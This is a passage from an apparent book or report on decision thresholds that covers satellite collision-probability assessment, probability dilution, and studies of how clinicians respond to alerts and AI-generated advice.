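Errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose the program gives 500 patients a 5 per cent risk and another 500 a 15 per cent risk, so it predicts 100 cases of appendicitis. If the disease is present in 12 per cent of the first group and 8 per cent of the second, the total is still 60 + 40 = 100. But if the threshold for acting is between 8 and 12 per cent, the program has given both groups the wrong advice.

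### Testing calibration near the threshold

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A program is well calibrated at 10 per cent if about one in ten of the patients it assigns that risk have appendicitis. To test this, a hospital can take all patients with a stated risk of 8 to 12 per cent and compare their average stated risk with the share who had appendicitis. A narrower band includes fewer patients, but in a wider one, errors above the threshold can cancel errors below it. The hospital also has to follow up the patients it sent home, because its decisions affect which outcomes it sees.

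The test's precision depends mainly on how many events it includes. To measure the real frequency to within a fifth of its value, with 95 per cent confidence, a tester needs roughly 96 × (1 − p) / p cases, where p is the probability at the threshold.

| Threshold | Range the test can confirm | Cases needed near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8–12% | 860 |
| 1% | 0.8–1.2% | 9,500 |
| 0.01% | 0.008–0.012% | 960,000 |

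If only one patient in 20 has a stated risk close to 10 per cent, the hospital needs the records of about 17,000 patients to find 860 such patients.

A record with no events is weak evidence that the risk is as low as stated. If nothing happens in n cases, the real frequency could still be as high as about 3/n. For example, if satellites go through 10,000 close approaches, each with a stated collision risk of 1 in 10,000, and none of them collides, the real risk could still be about three times the stated one.

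### How NASA handles a possible collision

In the August edition of its handbook for satellite operators, NASA (2026) divides collision avoidance into screening, risk assessment and mitigation.

The US Space Command screens each satellite's predicted path against a catalogue of tracked objects by moving an imaginary ellipsoid along the path and reporting every object that enters it. It does this at least once a day, and NASA recommends three times a day for satellites below 500 kilometres, where atmospheric drag is stronger.

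Most reported approaches are harmless, so the satellite's operator, or a company it hires, assesses the risk by calculating the probability of collision from the two predicted positions, the uncertainty in each and the objects' combined size. NASA recommends this probability as the main measure of risk, partly because it is already the industry standard, and advises operators to act if it exceeds 1 in 10,000 or if the predicted miss distance is smaller than the objects' combined radius.

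NASA treats the threshold as adjustable. A more cautious operator might choose 1 in 100,000. An operator with more warnings than it can handle might use 1 in 1,000 for collisions that would create little debris. NASA's analysts start paying attention to an approach when the collision probability reaches 1 in 10 million.

Mitigation usually means changing the satellite's orbit slightly. The aim is to reduce the collision probability to about 3.2 in a million or lower, without raising the risk from any other object above the threshold. NASA chose this target because reducing the risk from a single approach below that adds little to a satellite's lifetime safety.

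The satellite's owner or operator decides whether to manoeuvre. Space Command supplies the data but does not assess the risk. The operator has to decide by the "maneuver commitment point", the last moment that leaves enough time to prepare a manoeuvre. Moving early takes a smaller manoeuvre, but most risks fall as new tracking data come in, so an operator who waits often finds that no manoeuvre is needed. If the other object is also an active satellite, the two operators have to agree which one will move, because two uncoordinated manoeuvres could cause the collision they were meant to prevent. NASA also wants ground staff to be able to pause or abort any manoeuvre that an automated system plans.

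### A constellation with a much lower threshold

SpaceX's Starlink satellites, whose collision avoidance is largely automatic, manoeuvre when the probability of collision reaches 3 in 10 million, a threshold about 330 times lower than NASA's. They also use criteria based on miss distance. SpaceX (2026) reports the number of manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026 in a filing with the US communications regulator.

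| Satellites | Manoeuvres in six months | Average per satellite per year |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 65,137 | 36 |
| Second generation | 142,015 | 46 |
| Both | 207,152 | |

The total for the previous six months was 148,696, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. The 39 per cent rise partly depends on how many satellites SpaceX added, so it does not measure how much more dangerous each orbit became.

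Under the threshold formula, acting at 3 in 10 million is worthwhile if a collision is at least 3.3 million times as bad as a needless manoeuvre. Because the threshold is so low, nearly all of these manoeuvres were false alarms by design. If no satellite moved, 207,152 approaches would cause an average of 0.06 collisions at a collision probability exactly at the threshold, or 21 at a probability of 1 in 10,000. The real figure depends on how many approaches had probabilities far above the threshold.

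Even Starlink cannot test its probabilities by counting collisions. Testing a probability of 3 in 10 million would require about 320 million approaches close to that probability, or more than 700 years of manoeuvres at the current rate. The satellites would also have to stay on course so that operators could see which approaches ended in a collision.

### How poor data lower the probability

Two objects pass each other in a plane, with one of them at the centre. The other's estimated position is a distance d away, and the error in that estimate follows a bell curve of width σ. The objects collide if the real distance between them is less than their combined radius R.

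If R is much smaller than σ, the probability of collision is roughly the area of the collision circle, πR², multiplied by the height of the bell curve there, exp(−d²/2σ²) / (2πσ²). This simplifies to

probability ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The formula assumes the uncertainty is the same in every direction. Suppose the estimated miss distance is 200 metres and the combined radius is 5 metres.

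| σ | R² / 2σ² | exp(−d² / 2σ²) | Probability of collision | Advice at a threshold of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.005 | 0.00034 | 0.0000017 | Hold course |
| 141 m | 0.00063 | 0.37 | 0.00023 | Manoeuvre |
| 1,000 m | 0.0000125 | 0.98 | 0.000012 | Hold course |

With σ at 50 metres, the data give good reason to think that the objects will miss. With σ at 1,000 metres, the other object could be almost anywhere within a few kilometres, and a collision is improbable mainly because a 5-metre circle is a small target. Engineers call this drop in the probability "probability dilution", and because of it the poorest data in the table lead to the same advice as the best.

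For this miss distance, the system recommends a manoeuvre only if σ is between about 83 and 321 metres. If σ exceeds 354 metres, the system cannot recommend one at any miss distance, even if the best estimate is a direct hit.

In the 2023 edition of its handbook, NASA compares the problem to guessing whether two cars are next to each other in a large car park. If one car is on the left side and the other on the right, they are probably apart. If nobody knows where either car is, they are also probably apart, but only because the car park has so many spaces.

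Understating σ can be just as misleading. If the real σ is 85 metres, the probability of collision is 0.00011 and the satellite should move, but reporting 50 metres makes the risk look about 65 times lower. SpaceX, which has a commercial interest in stricter rules for its competitors, complains that some operators publish unrealistically small uncertainties and impossible paths for satellites in stable orbits.

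### The false confidence theorem

Dilution can keep a threshold from flagging a real collision. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) calculated how often a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000 would flag two objects that were going to collide. NASA analysts used that threshold at the time to identify high-risk approaches.

For a head-on collision, the calculation follows from the formula above. Call the threshold T. The system stays silent if the estimated miss distance is so large that exp(−d²/2σ²) is less than 2Tσ²/R². When the real miss distance is zero, tracking errors produce an estimate that large with a probability of exactly 2Tσ²/R². The chance that the system flags the collision is therefore

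1 − 2Tσ² / R²

or zero if this is negative. The table applies the formula to the older NASA threshold and the two current ones, again with a combined radius of 5 metres.

| σ | 4.4 in 10,000 (older NASA threshold) | 1 in 10,000 (NASA now) | 3 in 10 million (Starlink) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 91% | 98% | 99.99% |
| 100 m | 65% | 92% | 99.98% |
| 250 m | 0% | 50% | 99.85% |
| 1,000 m | 0% | 0% | 98% |

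Balch and colleagues conclude that no single threshold detects collisions with consistent reliability, because reliability also depends on the quality of the data. They consider lowering the threshold unproductive. The table supports their conclusion about consistency, but a threshold as low as Starlink's removes most of the problem at the uncertainties shown, although it requires a very large number of manoeuvres.

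Their theorem applies to any method that uses an ordinary probability distribution to describe uncertainty about a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the distance at which two objects will pass. For any level of confidence short of certainty, such as 99.9 per cent, and any frequency short of always, such as 99 times in 100, there is at least one false statement to which the method will give at least that much confidence at least that often.

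The proof uses a region around the true value that is so small that the distribution almost never gives it more than 0.1 per cent of the probability. The statement "the true value is outside this region" is false, but the distribution almost always gives it a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. More data don't remove the problem, because one can always choose a smaller region.

Such an artificial statement usually doesn't matter in practice. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check, in each application, whether the false statements that attract high confidence do matter. For satellites they do, because the small region is the collision circle and the false statement is that the satellites will miss each other.

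They blame a basic rule of probability, that any belief not assigned to "collision" must be assigned to "no collision". When σ is 1,000 metres, a collision probability of 0.0012 per cent therefore becomes 99.9988 per cent confidence in a miss, though the data hardly show where the objects are. They propose drawing an uncertainty region around each object's estimated position and manoeuvring if the regions overlap. The user limits the risk of missing a real collision by choosing the size of the regions.

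A simplified version for the example uses one circle around the estimated relative position, large enough to contain the real position 99 per cent of the time. Its radius is about 3.03σ, and the satellite manoeuvres if this circle touches the collision circle.

| σ | Radius of the 99% circle | Estimated miss distance | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 152 m | 200 m | Hold course |
| 141 m | 428 m | 200 m | Manoeuvre |
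| 1,000 m | 3,035 m | 200 m | Manoeuvre |

If the stated σ is correct, this rule flags at least 99 per cent of real collisions, whatever the value of σ. But when σ is 1,000 metres, it requires a manoeuvre for every object estimated to miss by less than about 3 kilometres.

### Why NASA keeps the collision probability

NASA staff accept that dilution is a real problem. Hejduk, Snow and Newman write that the collision probability can create a false sense of safety when the positions are very uncertain. The 2023 handbook warns that a low probability based on poor data does not show that a satellite is safe. NASA still defends the measure for practical and theoretical reasons.

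The practical reason is that a rule based on overlapping regions would require 6 to 10 times as many manoeuvres, according to an analysis for a satellite in a circular orbit at 700 kilometres. Each manoeuvre would also have to be larger, because the satellite would need to clear a wide region of uncertainty. Manoeuvres use fuel and interrupt the satellite's mission, and the operator may need further ones to return it to its proper orbit. NASA's stated aim is to take prudent measures at reasonable cost, not to eliminate the risk.

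The theoretical reason concerns untracked debris. A NASA debris model from 2020 contained over 300,000 objects larger than a centimetre, big enough to disable a satellite, while a future catalogue might cover 30,000 to 50,000. Operators can do nothing about roughly 85 per cent of the objects that threaten them. Under the overlap rule, an operator would make larger manoeuvres as the data got worse, then none once there were no data. NASA considers this inconsistent. Its own approach treats a poorly tracked object much like an untracked one.

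The practical argument is much stronger than the theoretical one. Whether moving away from a tracked object is worth the fuel depends on how many collisions such manoeuvres would prevent, not on whether the operator can also avoid untracked debris. If the collision probability in the example is accurate, the manoeuvre would prevent a collision about once in 80,000 times when σ is 1,000 metres and about once in 4,300 times when σ is 141 metres. An operator that can make only a limited number of manoeuvres should use them on the better-tracked objects.

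NASA is right that the collision probability is a sensible way to decide which approaches deserve a manoeuvre. But Balch and colleagues are also right that a system using it can miss most or all of the real collisions among poorly tracked objects, so the lack of a warning is not evidence of safety. In medical terms, NASA's argument is about how many positive results are correct, while theirs is about the test's sensitivity, the share of real cases it detects.

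NASA's side of the argument also depends on an assumption. *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, by Morris, Hejduk and Newman, shows that the standard calculation treats every possible miss distance and direction as equally likely before anyone has tracked the objects. This may be reasonable when nothing favours one path over another, but it does not mean that all paths are equally frequent. For example, if two operators deliberately keep their satellites apart, near misses will be rarer than the calculation assumes, and the stated probability may differ from the long-run frequency of collisions.

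Morris and colleagues illustrate this with the Hubble Space Telescope, which cannot manoeuvre. They combined the collision probabilities for its close approaches from 2021 to 2024 into a total risk of about 1.2 per cent. They question whether this means that 1,000 identical telescopes in the same orbit over the same period would have about 12 collisions. One telescope's record is not enough to tell, because even if the true risk were three times the stated figure, Hubble would have a more than 96 per cent chance of avoiding a collision in that period.

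They also simulated what would have happened if Hubble could manoeuvre. Acting one day ahead on every approach with a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 would have reduced the total stated risk by only 32 per cent. Most of the remaining risk came from the many approaches below the threshold, each of which was unlikely to cause a collision. Morris and colleagues want more care when the collision probability is used to estimate long-term risk, but they don't conclude that operators should abandon it for individual decisions.

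### Checking the data first

A system should check its data before it compares a probability with the threshold. NASA calls data "actionable" if they are good enough to support a decision, and warns that a manoeuvre based on bad data can make a collision more likely. A set of checks for satellites might include:

- **Age.** In NASA's example, an operator submits a path at noon that starts from the satellite's position at midnight. If screening takes eight hours and analysis two, the data are 22 hours old when the result arrives.
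- **Amount of tracking.** NASA generally rejects a prediction that extends further ahead than the period covered by the tracking data behind it.
- **Missing uncertainty.** Without a value of σ for both objects, the system cannot calculate the usual probability and has to use another method.
- **Plausibility.** A satellite in a stable orbit should not have a predicted path that runs into the ground.

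The system should also use the latest data. According to *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, NASA's assessment can be several hours more recent than the latest message from the US Department of Defense, so the two offices may report different probabilities for the same close approach.

Testing σ is much easier than testing the collision probability, because an operator can check every prediction by comparing an object's expected position with where it later turned out to be. If σ is correct and the errors follow a bell curve in two dimensions, about 39 per cent of them will be smaller than σ, 86 per cent smaller than 2σ and 99 per cent smaller than 3σ. A few hundred predictions are enough to show, for example, that a reported σ of 50 metres should be 85.

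This test is less informative about very large errors. With σ at 50 metres, a collision in the example would require an error of about 4σ, and the bell curve predicts that only one error in 3,000 will be larger than that. If errors that large are ten times as common as predicted, a few hundred predictions will probably not show it clearly.

### Testing the worst case

After these checks, the system should test whether a plausible change in σ would alter its advice. σ might change because the stated value is wrong or because new tracking reduces it. The table covers both cases for the same approach, keeping the estimated miss distance at 200 metres.

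| Stated σ | Probability as stated | Highest if the real σ is 50% to 150% of the stated one | Highest if new tracking reduces σ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.0000017 | 0.000064 | 0.0000017 | Hold course |
| 141 m | 0.00023 | 0.00023 | 0.00023 | Manoeuvre |
| 1,000 m | 0.000012 | 0.000046 | 0.00023 | Cannot advise |

With σ at 50 metres, the probability stays below 0.0001 throughout, so the advice to hold course is well supported. But if the real σ could be 100 metres, the probability could be 0.00017, and the system should no longer give that advice. The range of plausible σ values should therefore come from the operator's record of past errors.

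When σ is 1,000 metres, the stated probability is too low to justify a manoeuvre, but better tracking could reveal a serious risk. For a combined radius R and an estimated miss distance d, the highest possible probability is about R² / (2.72 × d²). If R is 5 metres, this maximum falls below 0.0001 once d exceeds 303 metres.

Satcat, a commercial collision warning service, detects dilution and reports a maximum probability alongside the usual one. The 2023 NASA handbook suggests calculating this maximum when a collision would create a lot of debris. If even the maximum is below the threshold, NASA sees little reason for a more cautious approach. If it is above the threshold, the operator should try to get more tracking and may be justified in moving the spacecraft.

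The maximum alone is a poor trigger for a manoeuvre, because new tracking also changes the estimated miss distance. Suppose new tracking reduces σ from 1,000 to 141 metres. If all miss distances and directions were equally likely at the outset, the new estimate would be close enough to require a manoeuvre only about 4 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the operator would have good reason to hold course. More tracking is therefore usually a better response than an immediate manoeuvre, if it can arrive before the commitment point.

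### When the system should decline to advise

"Cannot advise" means that the evidence does not support a choice between acting and holding back, which makes it different from both "hold course" and "wait for more data". Like advice to wait, it needs a deadline and a default, but it should also give the reason and the information that would help. For the satellite with σ at 1,000 metres, the system might report that the other object's position is too uncertain, that another radar observation could make a recommendation possible, and that the operator has nine hours left.

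A hospital program can use the same output to decide whether it needs a missing test result before giving advice. Suppose it puts a patient's risk of appendicitis at 6 per cent, but the risk could plausibly be from 2 to 20 per cent because his blood count is missing. If the threshold for surgery is 10 per cent, the program should request the blood count instead of advising against surgery. If the plausible range were 2 to 8 per cent, the blood count would not change the advice, and the program could recommend waiting.

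When a poorly tracked object has a low collision probability, NASA's default is not to maneuver. The operator of a crewed spacecraft might reasonably choose to maneuver anyway, because a collision could kill people.

A system can look better than it is if the cases on which it gives no advice are left out of the results. Suppose a program is used to check 1,000 patients for appendicitis, and 20 of them have it. The program gives no advice on 100 difficult cases, including 12 of the 20, and correctly identifies seven of the remaining eight. It finds 88 per cent of the appendicitis cases among patients for whom it gives advice, but only 35 per cent among all patients. A hospital should report both figures, along with how often the program gave no advice and what happened to those patients.

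## Presenting the recommendation to the person who decides

The way a system presents its recommendation affects how often people follow it, including how often they follow it when it is wrong. Suppose a hospital's program puts a patient's risk of appendicitis at 15 per cent, above the hospital's 10 per cent threshold for operating. The screen could show the surgeon the word "operate", the 15 per cent figure, or the findings behind it, such as pain that has moved to the lower right abdomen. It could appear before or after he forms his own view, and it could interrupt him or wait until he looks. The program could also let him refuse with one click or require him to write down why.

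### Showing an action or a probability

A recommendation such as "Operate: risk 15 per cent, threshold 10 per cent" fits on one line and lets a surgeon see whether he disagrees with the prediction or with the weighing of harms. If the system shows only "operate", the advice is quicker to read, but a surgeon who would use a higher threshold for a frail patient cannot tell whether it still applies. If the system shows only the predicted risk, he has to supply the threshold himself.

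A warning about risk can save lives even if it names no treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients and 39 physicians. A program analysed the patients' electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. For patients in the intervention group, it sent the physician a report and a warning if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of these patients died, compared with 4.3 per cent of the others, or about one death fewer per 143 patients. The difference came mainly from patients the program classed as high-risk, as we would expect if the warnings caused it. This is unusually good evidence for a warning system because the trial measured deaths. The trial did not test whether naming an action would have worked better.

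### Interrupting the user

An alert can block the user until they respond, or it can stay at the edge of the screen. Prescribing software uses both kinds and logs the responses, so hospitals have large records of how people treat a computer's advice.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, examined 123,914 prescriptions that a rule-based program flagged in 2024 at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital. The hospital used three levels of alert. The researchers counted an alert as successful if the doctor did not issue the flagged prescription.

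| Level | What a doctor who disagreed had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Not issued | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Write down a reason | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription anyway | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |

The figure for mandatory alerts measures enforcement, because the software was supposed to block the prescription until the doctor changed it. Such an alert is closer to an automatic controller than to advice.

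The hospital did not assign alerts to the reminder and warning levels at random, so the gap between them may partly reflect the kinds of problem they flagged. Doctors withdrew 67.8 per cent of the prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency, but only 1.7 per cent of those flagged because the drug did not suit the diagnosis. Wrong doses of one nasal spray, mostly for children, accounted for 15,113 of the 40,877 withdrawn prescriptions. Turning every reminder into a warning would therefore not necessarily stop half of the prescriptions that reminders flag.

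Responses vary just as widely when the alert stays the same. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) studied pop-up alerts at Sanford Health, an American hospital group, in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. Some patients have a gene variant that makes them clear ibuprofen and similar painkillers slowly, which may raise the risk of side effects. When a doctor ordered one of these drugs for such a patient, the alert explained the problem and preselected removing the order. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 62.6 per cent, between May 2020 and December 2024.

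| Specialty | Alerts | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 75 | 72 | 96% |
| Inpatient | 462 | 396 | 86% |
| Orthopaedics | 371 | 255 | 69% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 156 | 92 | 59% |
| Pain | 54 | 30 | 56% |
| Family and internal medicine | 1,008 | 485 | 48% |
| Rheumatology | 112 | 48 | 43% |

Much of this variation probably reflects the patients' histories. Doctors accepted 96 per cent of alerts for patients with no earlier prescription for such a painkiller, but only 40 per cent for patients who had one. If the last prescription was less than 409 days old, they accepted 25 per cent. A rheumatologist whose patient has taken the drug for years without trouble has information that the alert does not use. She may instead be renewing the prescription out of habit, and the log looks the same in both cases. Primary care doctors still had 2.7 times the odds of overriding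 after the researchers adjusted for history, so history does not explain all of the variation.

Interrupting doctors may also work better for some kinds of advice than for others. Massmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which pop-ups were better at getting doctors to choose a new drug, while passive messages were better at getting them to change a dose. The guidelines recommend a lower dose for most of the Sanford patients, yet only 73 of the doctors' 2,842 recorded responses were dose changes. A passive note beside the dose field might have worked better for these patients.

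The figures from Sanford and Shanghai are both less extreme than the override rates usually quoted for medical alerts. Massmann and colleagues cite a range of 49 to 96 per cent across alerts of all kinds. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) puts the rate for drug-interaction alerts above 90 per cent, but doesn't give the numbers of alerts and overrides. The rate is hard to use without them, because readers can't tell whether it describes one rule that triggers too many alerts or a whole hospital.

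### Demanding a reason

Asking doctors to give a reason for an override makes overriding more work than agreeing. The extra work might make a doctor think again, or it might lead a tired doctor to accept a recommendation they disagree with.

The Shanghai figures do not show which. Doctors withheld only 3.1 per cent of the prescriptions for which they had written a reason, compared with 40.9 per cent of the rest. But they wrote reasons because they had already decided to issue the prescription, so the low figure does not mean asking for a reason had no effect. Other doctors may have revised a prescription to avoid typing a reason.

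*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people recruited online checked suggested values for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Some participants had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, which made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Financial incentives had no consistent effect. The participants were not experts, and finding a number is different from justifying a medical decision, but the same temptation to agree exists wherever disagreeing takes more work.

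A designer who wants reasons for overrides should make them quick to give, for example with a short list that includes "patient already tolerates this drug". Asking for an equally short reason after some acceptances would make the effort of accepting and overriding more equal. The reasons also help to find faulty alerts later.

### What an override rate leaves out

Two hospitals can have the same override rate even if doctors in one reject many more correct alerts. Suppose each hospital receives 1,000 alerts, of which 400 are correct, and its doctors override 600. In the first hospital, they override only the 600 wrong alerts. In the second, they override 60 per cent of all alerts without reading them, and so reject about 240 of the correct ones.

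To tell these hospitals apart, someone has to judge the individual cases. At the Shanghai hospital, pharmacists reviewed a small number of the prescriptions that doctors wanted to issue despite a warning. They approved 868 of the 1,089 they decided on, or about four in five. These judgements were quick, because the software let a prescription through if a pharmacist did not answer within 30 seconds, but they still suggest that a good many overrides were reasonable.

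In another setting, most overrides ended badly. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images, saw a program's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the program's in 499 of 1,300 assessments.

| Response to the program's answer | Cases | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 395 | 379 (95.9%) |
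| Rejected | 104 | 33 (31.7%) |

Doctors overrode the program 21 per cent of the time, and two-thirds of these overrides ended in a wrong diagnosis. Professors of ear medicine overrode it about twice as often as junior doctors, but their final diagnosis was right in only 11 of their 26 overrides.

Acceptance rates can also be misleading. Massmann and colleagues counted an alert as accepted if the doctor replaced the painkiller with a different kind, such as an opioid, which carries its own risks. They think many of these patients would have received an opioid anyway. But a hospital that rewarded doctors for a high acceptance rate would credit them for the switch whether or not it helped the patient.

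### When the advice is wrong

Wrong advice can mislead even very experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The AI was simulated, and a real product might be wrong less often or in more obvious ways.

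*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors correct such mistakes once they see what happens to their patients. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and learned at once whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to how patients responded to the drug. In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless.

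At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Drug works equally for all (105 physicians) | Drug is useless (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

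In the first experiment, a physician who treated patients at these average rates would see about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients recover, but only about 14 of the 30 others, because the physician would withhold an effective drug from more of them.

The labels also limited the evidence that could have shown they were misleading. A physician who treats 89 per cent of the "high sensitivity" group leaves only about three of its 30 patients untreated, too few to show how patients do without the drug. But this cannot fully explain the physicians' ratings, because in the second experiment the average physician treated about 11 of the "low sensitivity" patients and left 19 untreated. Both sets recovered at about the same rate, yet physicians still rated the drug at 47.

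Vinas and colleagues admit that the physicians may have had a sensible reason to trust the labels. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody told them that the system was experimental, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications. These reasons are a fair defence of the first few decisions, but a weaker one of the ratings at the end, when each physician had seen 60 outcomes.

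The experiments also show that a system can influence treatment without recommending anything. The AI only sorted patients into two groups, and the physicians inferred from the groups how to treat them.

Evidence is mixed on whether it is safer to give the job to people who distrust AI. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, sceptical participants found more errors than those who liked automation. But in the first of the two physician experiments, neither general attitudes to AI nor the perceived reliability of this system had a significant effect on whom the physicians treated.

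### Asking for the person's own view first

A common proposal is to make users record a decision before the system shows its advice. They then have to look at the evidence themselves, and the advice should only adjust a view they already hold. Psychologists call this kind of measure cognitive forcing.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of a program that gradually failed. All of them read that the program was 96 per cent accurate, but it was right for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the program's answer before they gave their own. The other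 half answered first, then saw the program's answer and could change theirs.

With the program's help, participants got 81.5 per cent right in the first block, which was worse than the program alone. As the program deteriorated, they did better than it did but worse than people working unaided. In the last block, the program always gave the wrong one of two possible answers, so participants were right exactly when they rejected its advice. Their accuracy was 58.3 per cent, which means they followed wrong advice about 42 per cent of the time.

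Answering first did not protect them. In the last block, the group that answered first got 52.1 per cent right, compared with 64.6 per cent for the group that saw the advice first. With 24 people in each group, the margin of error on this gap is about 14 percentage points, so it is weak evidence that answering first does harm. The experiment is better evidence that answering first is not a dependable safeguard.

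Changes in the participants' confidence may help explain this. In the group that answered first, unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but people became less sure of their first answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, cautiously, that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led physicians to doubt themselves rather than the program. They could then see each disagreement as another mistake of their own. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the program had got worse, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

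The experiment was artificial in some ways. The program always declined in the same order, nobody saw a real patient, and in the last block the sound did not match the picture on the screen. The mismatch was meant as an extra clue that something was wrong, but it makes that block's results harder to interpret. A hospital using a real program should still assume that its doctors will not notice a gradual failure, and the hospital should monitor the program's accuracy itself.

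Having people answer before they see the advice can work well when the program is good. The ear clinicians also did this, and after seeing the advice they corrected 384 of their errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The figures do not include a group that saw the advice first, so the gain may be due to the program rather than the order.

A hospital also needs to record first answers, at least for a sample of cases, to tell whether a doctor who agrees with the program was persuaded or already held that view. Schlicker and colleagues found that their participants did worse with the failing program than without it, which they could tell only because half the participants had answered first.

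### Language models, and good advice that goes unused

Trials of language models with clinicians have produced mixed results. The review that describes the electrocardiogram trial also covers a trial in which 50 physicians worked through standard diagnostic cases. Those who could use a language model scored a median of 76 per cent for their reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for those with only their usual resources.

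The gain was larger on a narrower task. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, a 2026 study, physicians classified deposits in the neck arteries from written scan reports. The most common mistake was to place the most serious type of deposit in a milder class. Junior physicians made this mistake 88 times on their own and 21 times with help from DeepSeek-R1, a language model. But in 33 of their 800 readings, they were right without the model and wrong with it. Most of these new errors involved ambiguous reports or deposits on the border between two types. An overall accuracy figure would hide these errors. A hospital would want to know about them because a second opinion seems most useful in borderline cases.

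In daily use, people may ignore a language model's advice rather than trust it too much. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* evaluates a model that gave advice inside the medical records software of 16 clinics in Kenya. A minority of its suggestions did not fit the case. Clinicians told researchers that these suggestions made them lose confidence in the tool, and they also ignored many of its useful recommendations. This resembles alert fatigue, except that the cause was a few bad suggestions rather than many false alarms.

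Long experience can have a similar effect. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, a program identified every case of severe narrowing of the aortic valve, while cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6 per cent. The cardiologists' reporting of the disease changed little when they saw the program's advice, especially among the most experienced. But they reported faster and agreed more often on whom to refer for further tests. So the same design can fail in opposite ways, depending on whether its users have settled habits or doubt their own judgement.

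### When disagreeing is costly

Some people follow advice they disagree with because they fear the consequences of rejecting it and being wrong. If a program recommends operating but the surgeon waits and the appendix bursts, he may face an inquiry that he would have avoided if the program had also recommended waiting. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this situation mathematically. Its main example is a judge who is reluctant to release a defendant after advice to detain him.

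In the earlier threshold formula, with a benefit B of 9 and a cost H of 1, the surgeon should operate at a risk of 10 per cent. Now let X be the extra penalty he expects if he rejects advice to operate and the patient turns out to have appendicitis. After such advice, his personal threshold becomes

H / (B + H + X)

If X is 10, the threshold falls to 5 per cent. Suppose the program recommends an operation, but the surgeon has learned something from the patient's wife that lowers the risk to 7 per cent. He should wait, but he operates to protect himself. To others, this looks the same as operating on a patient at 40 per cent, so nobody else learns what he knows, and it doesn't help the patient.

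A penalty for operating needlessly against advice to wait has the opposite effect. If the penalty is Y, the threshold after that advice becomes (H + Y) / (B + H + Y), which is 25 per cent when Y is 2. McLaughlin and Spiess expect this penalty to be smaller in practice because a needless test or detention seldom causes an outcry.

They illustrate the effect on the designer's choices with a simple game. The person and the system each receive a random number between 0 and 1, which the other cannot see. The feared event is coming if the two numbers add up to at least 1. The system recommends acting if its number is above a cut-off, and the person then decides. Suppose acting needlessly and missing an event each carry a loss of 1, and the person loses another 2 for missing an event after the system recommended acting. The table gives the share of wrong decisions.

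| What the system tells the person | No penalty for disagreeing | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| "Act" or "hold back", cut-off at 0.5 | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| "Act" or "hold back", best cut-off | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| "Act", "don't know" or "hold back", best cut-offs | 8.3% | 8.9% |

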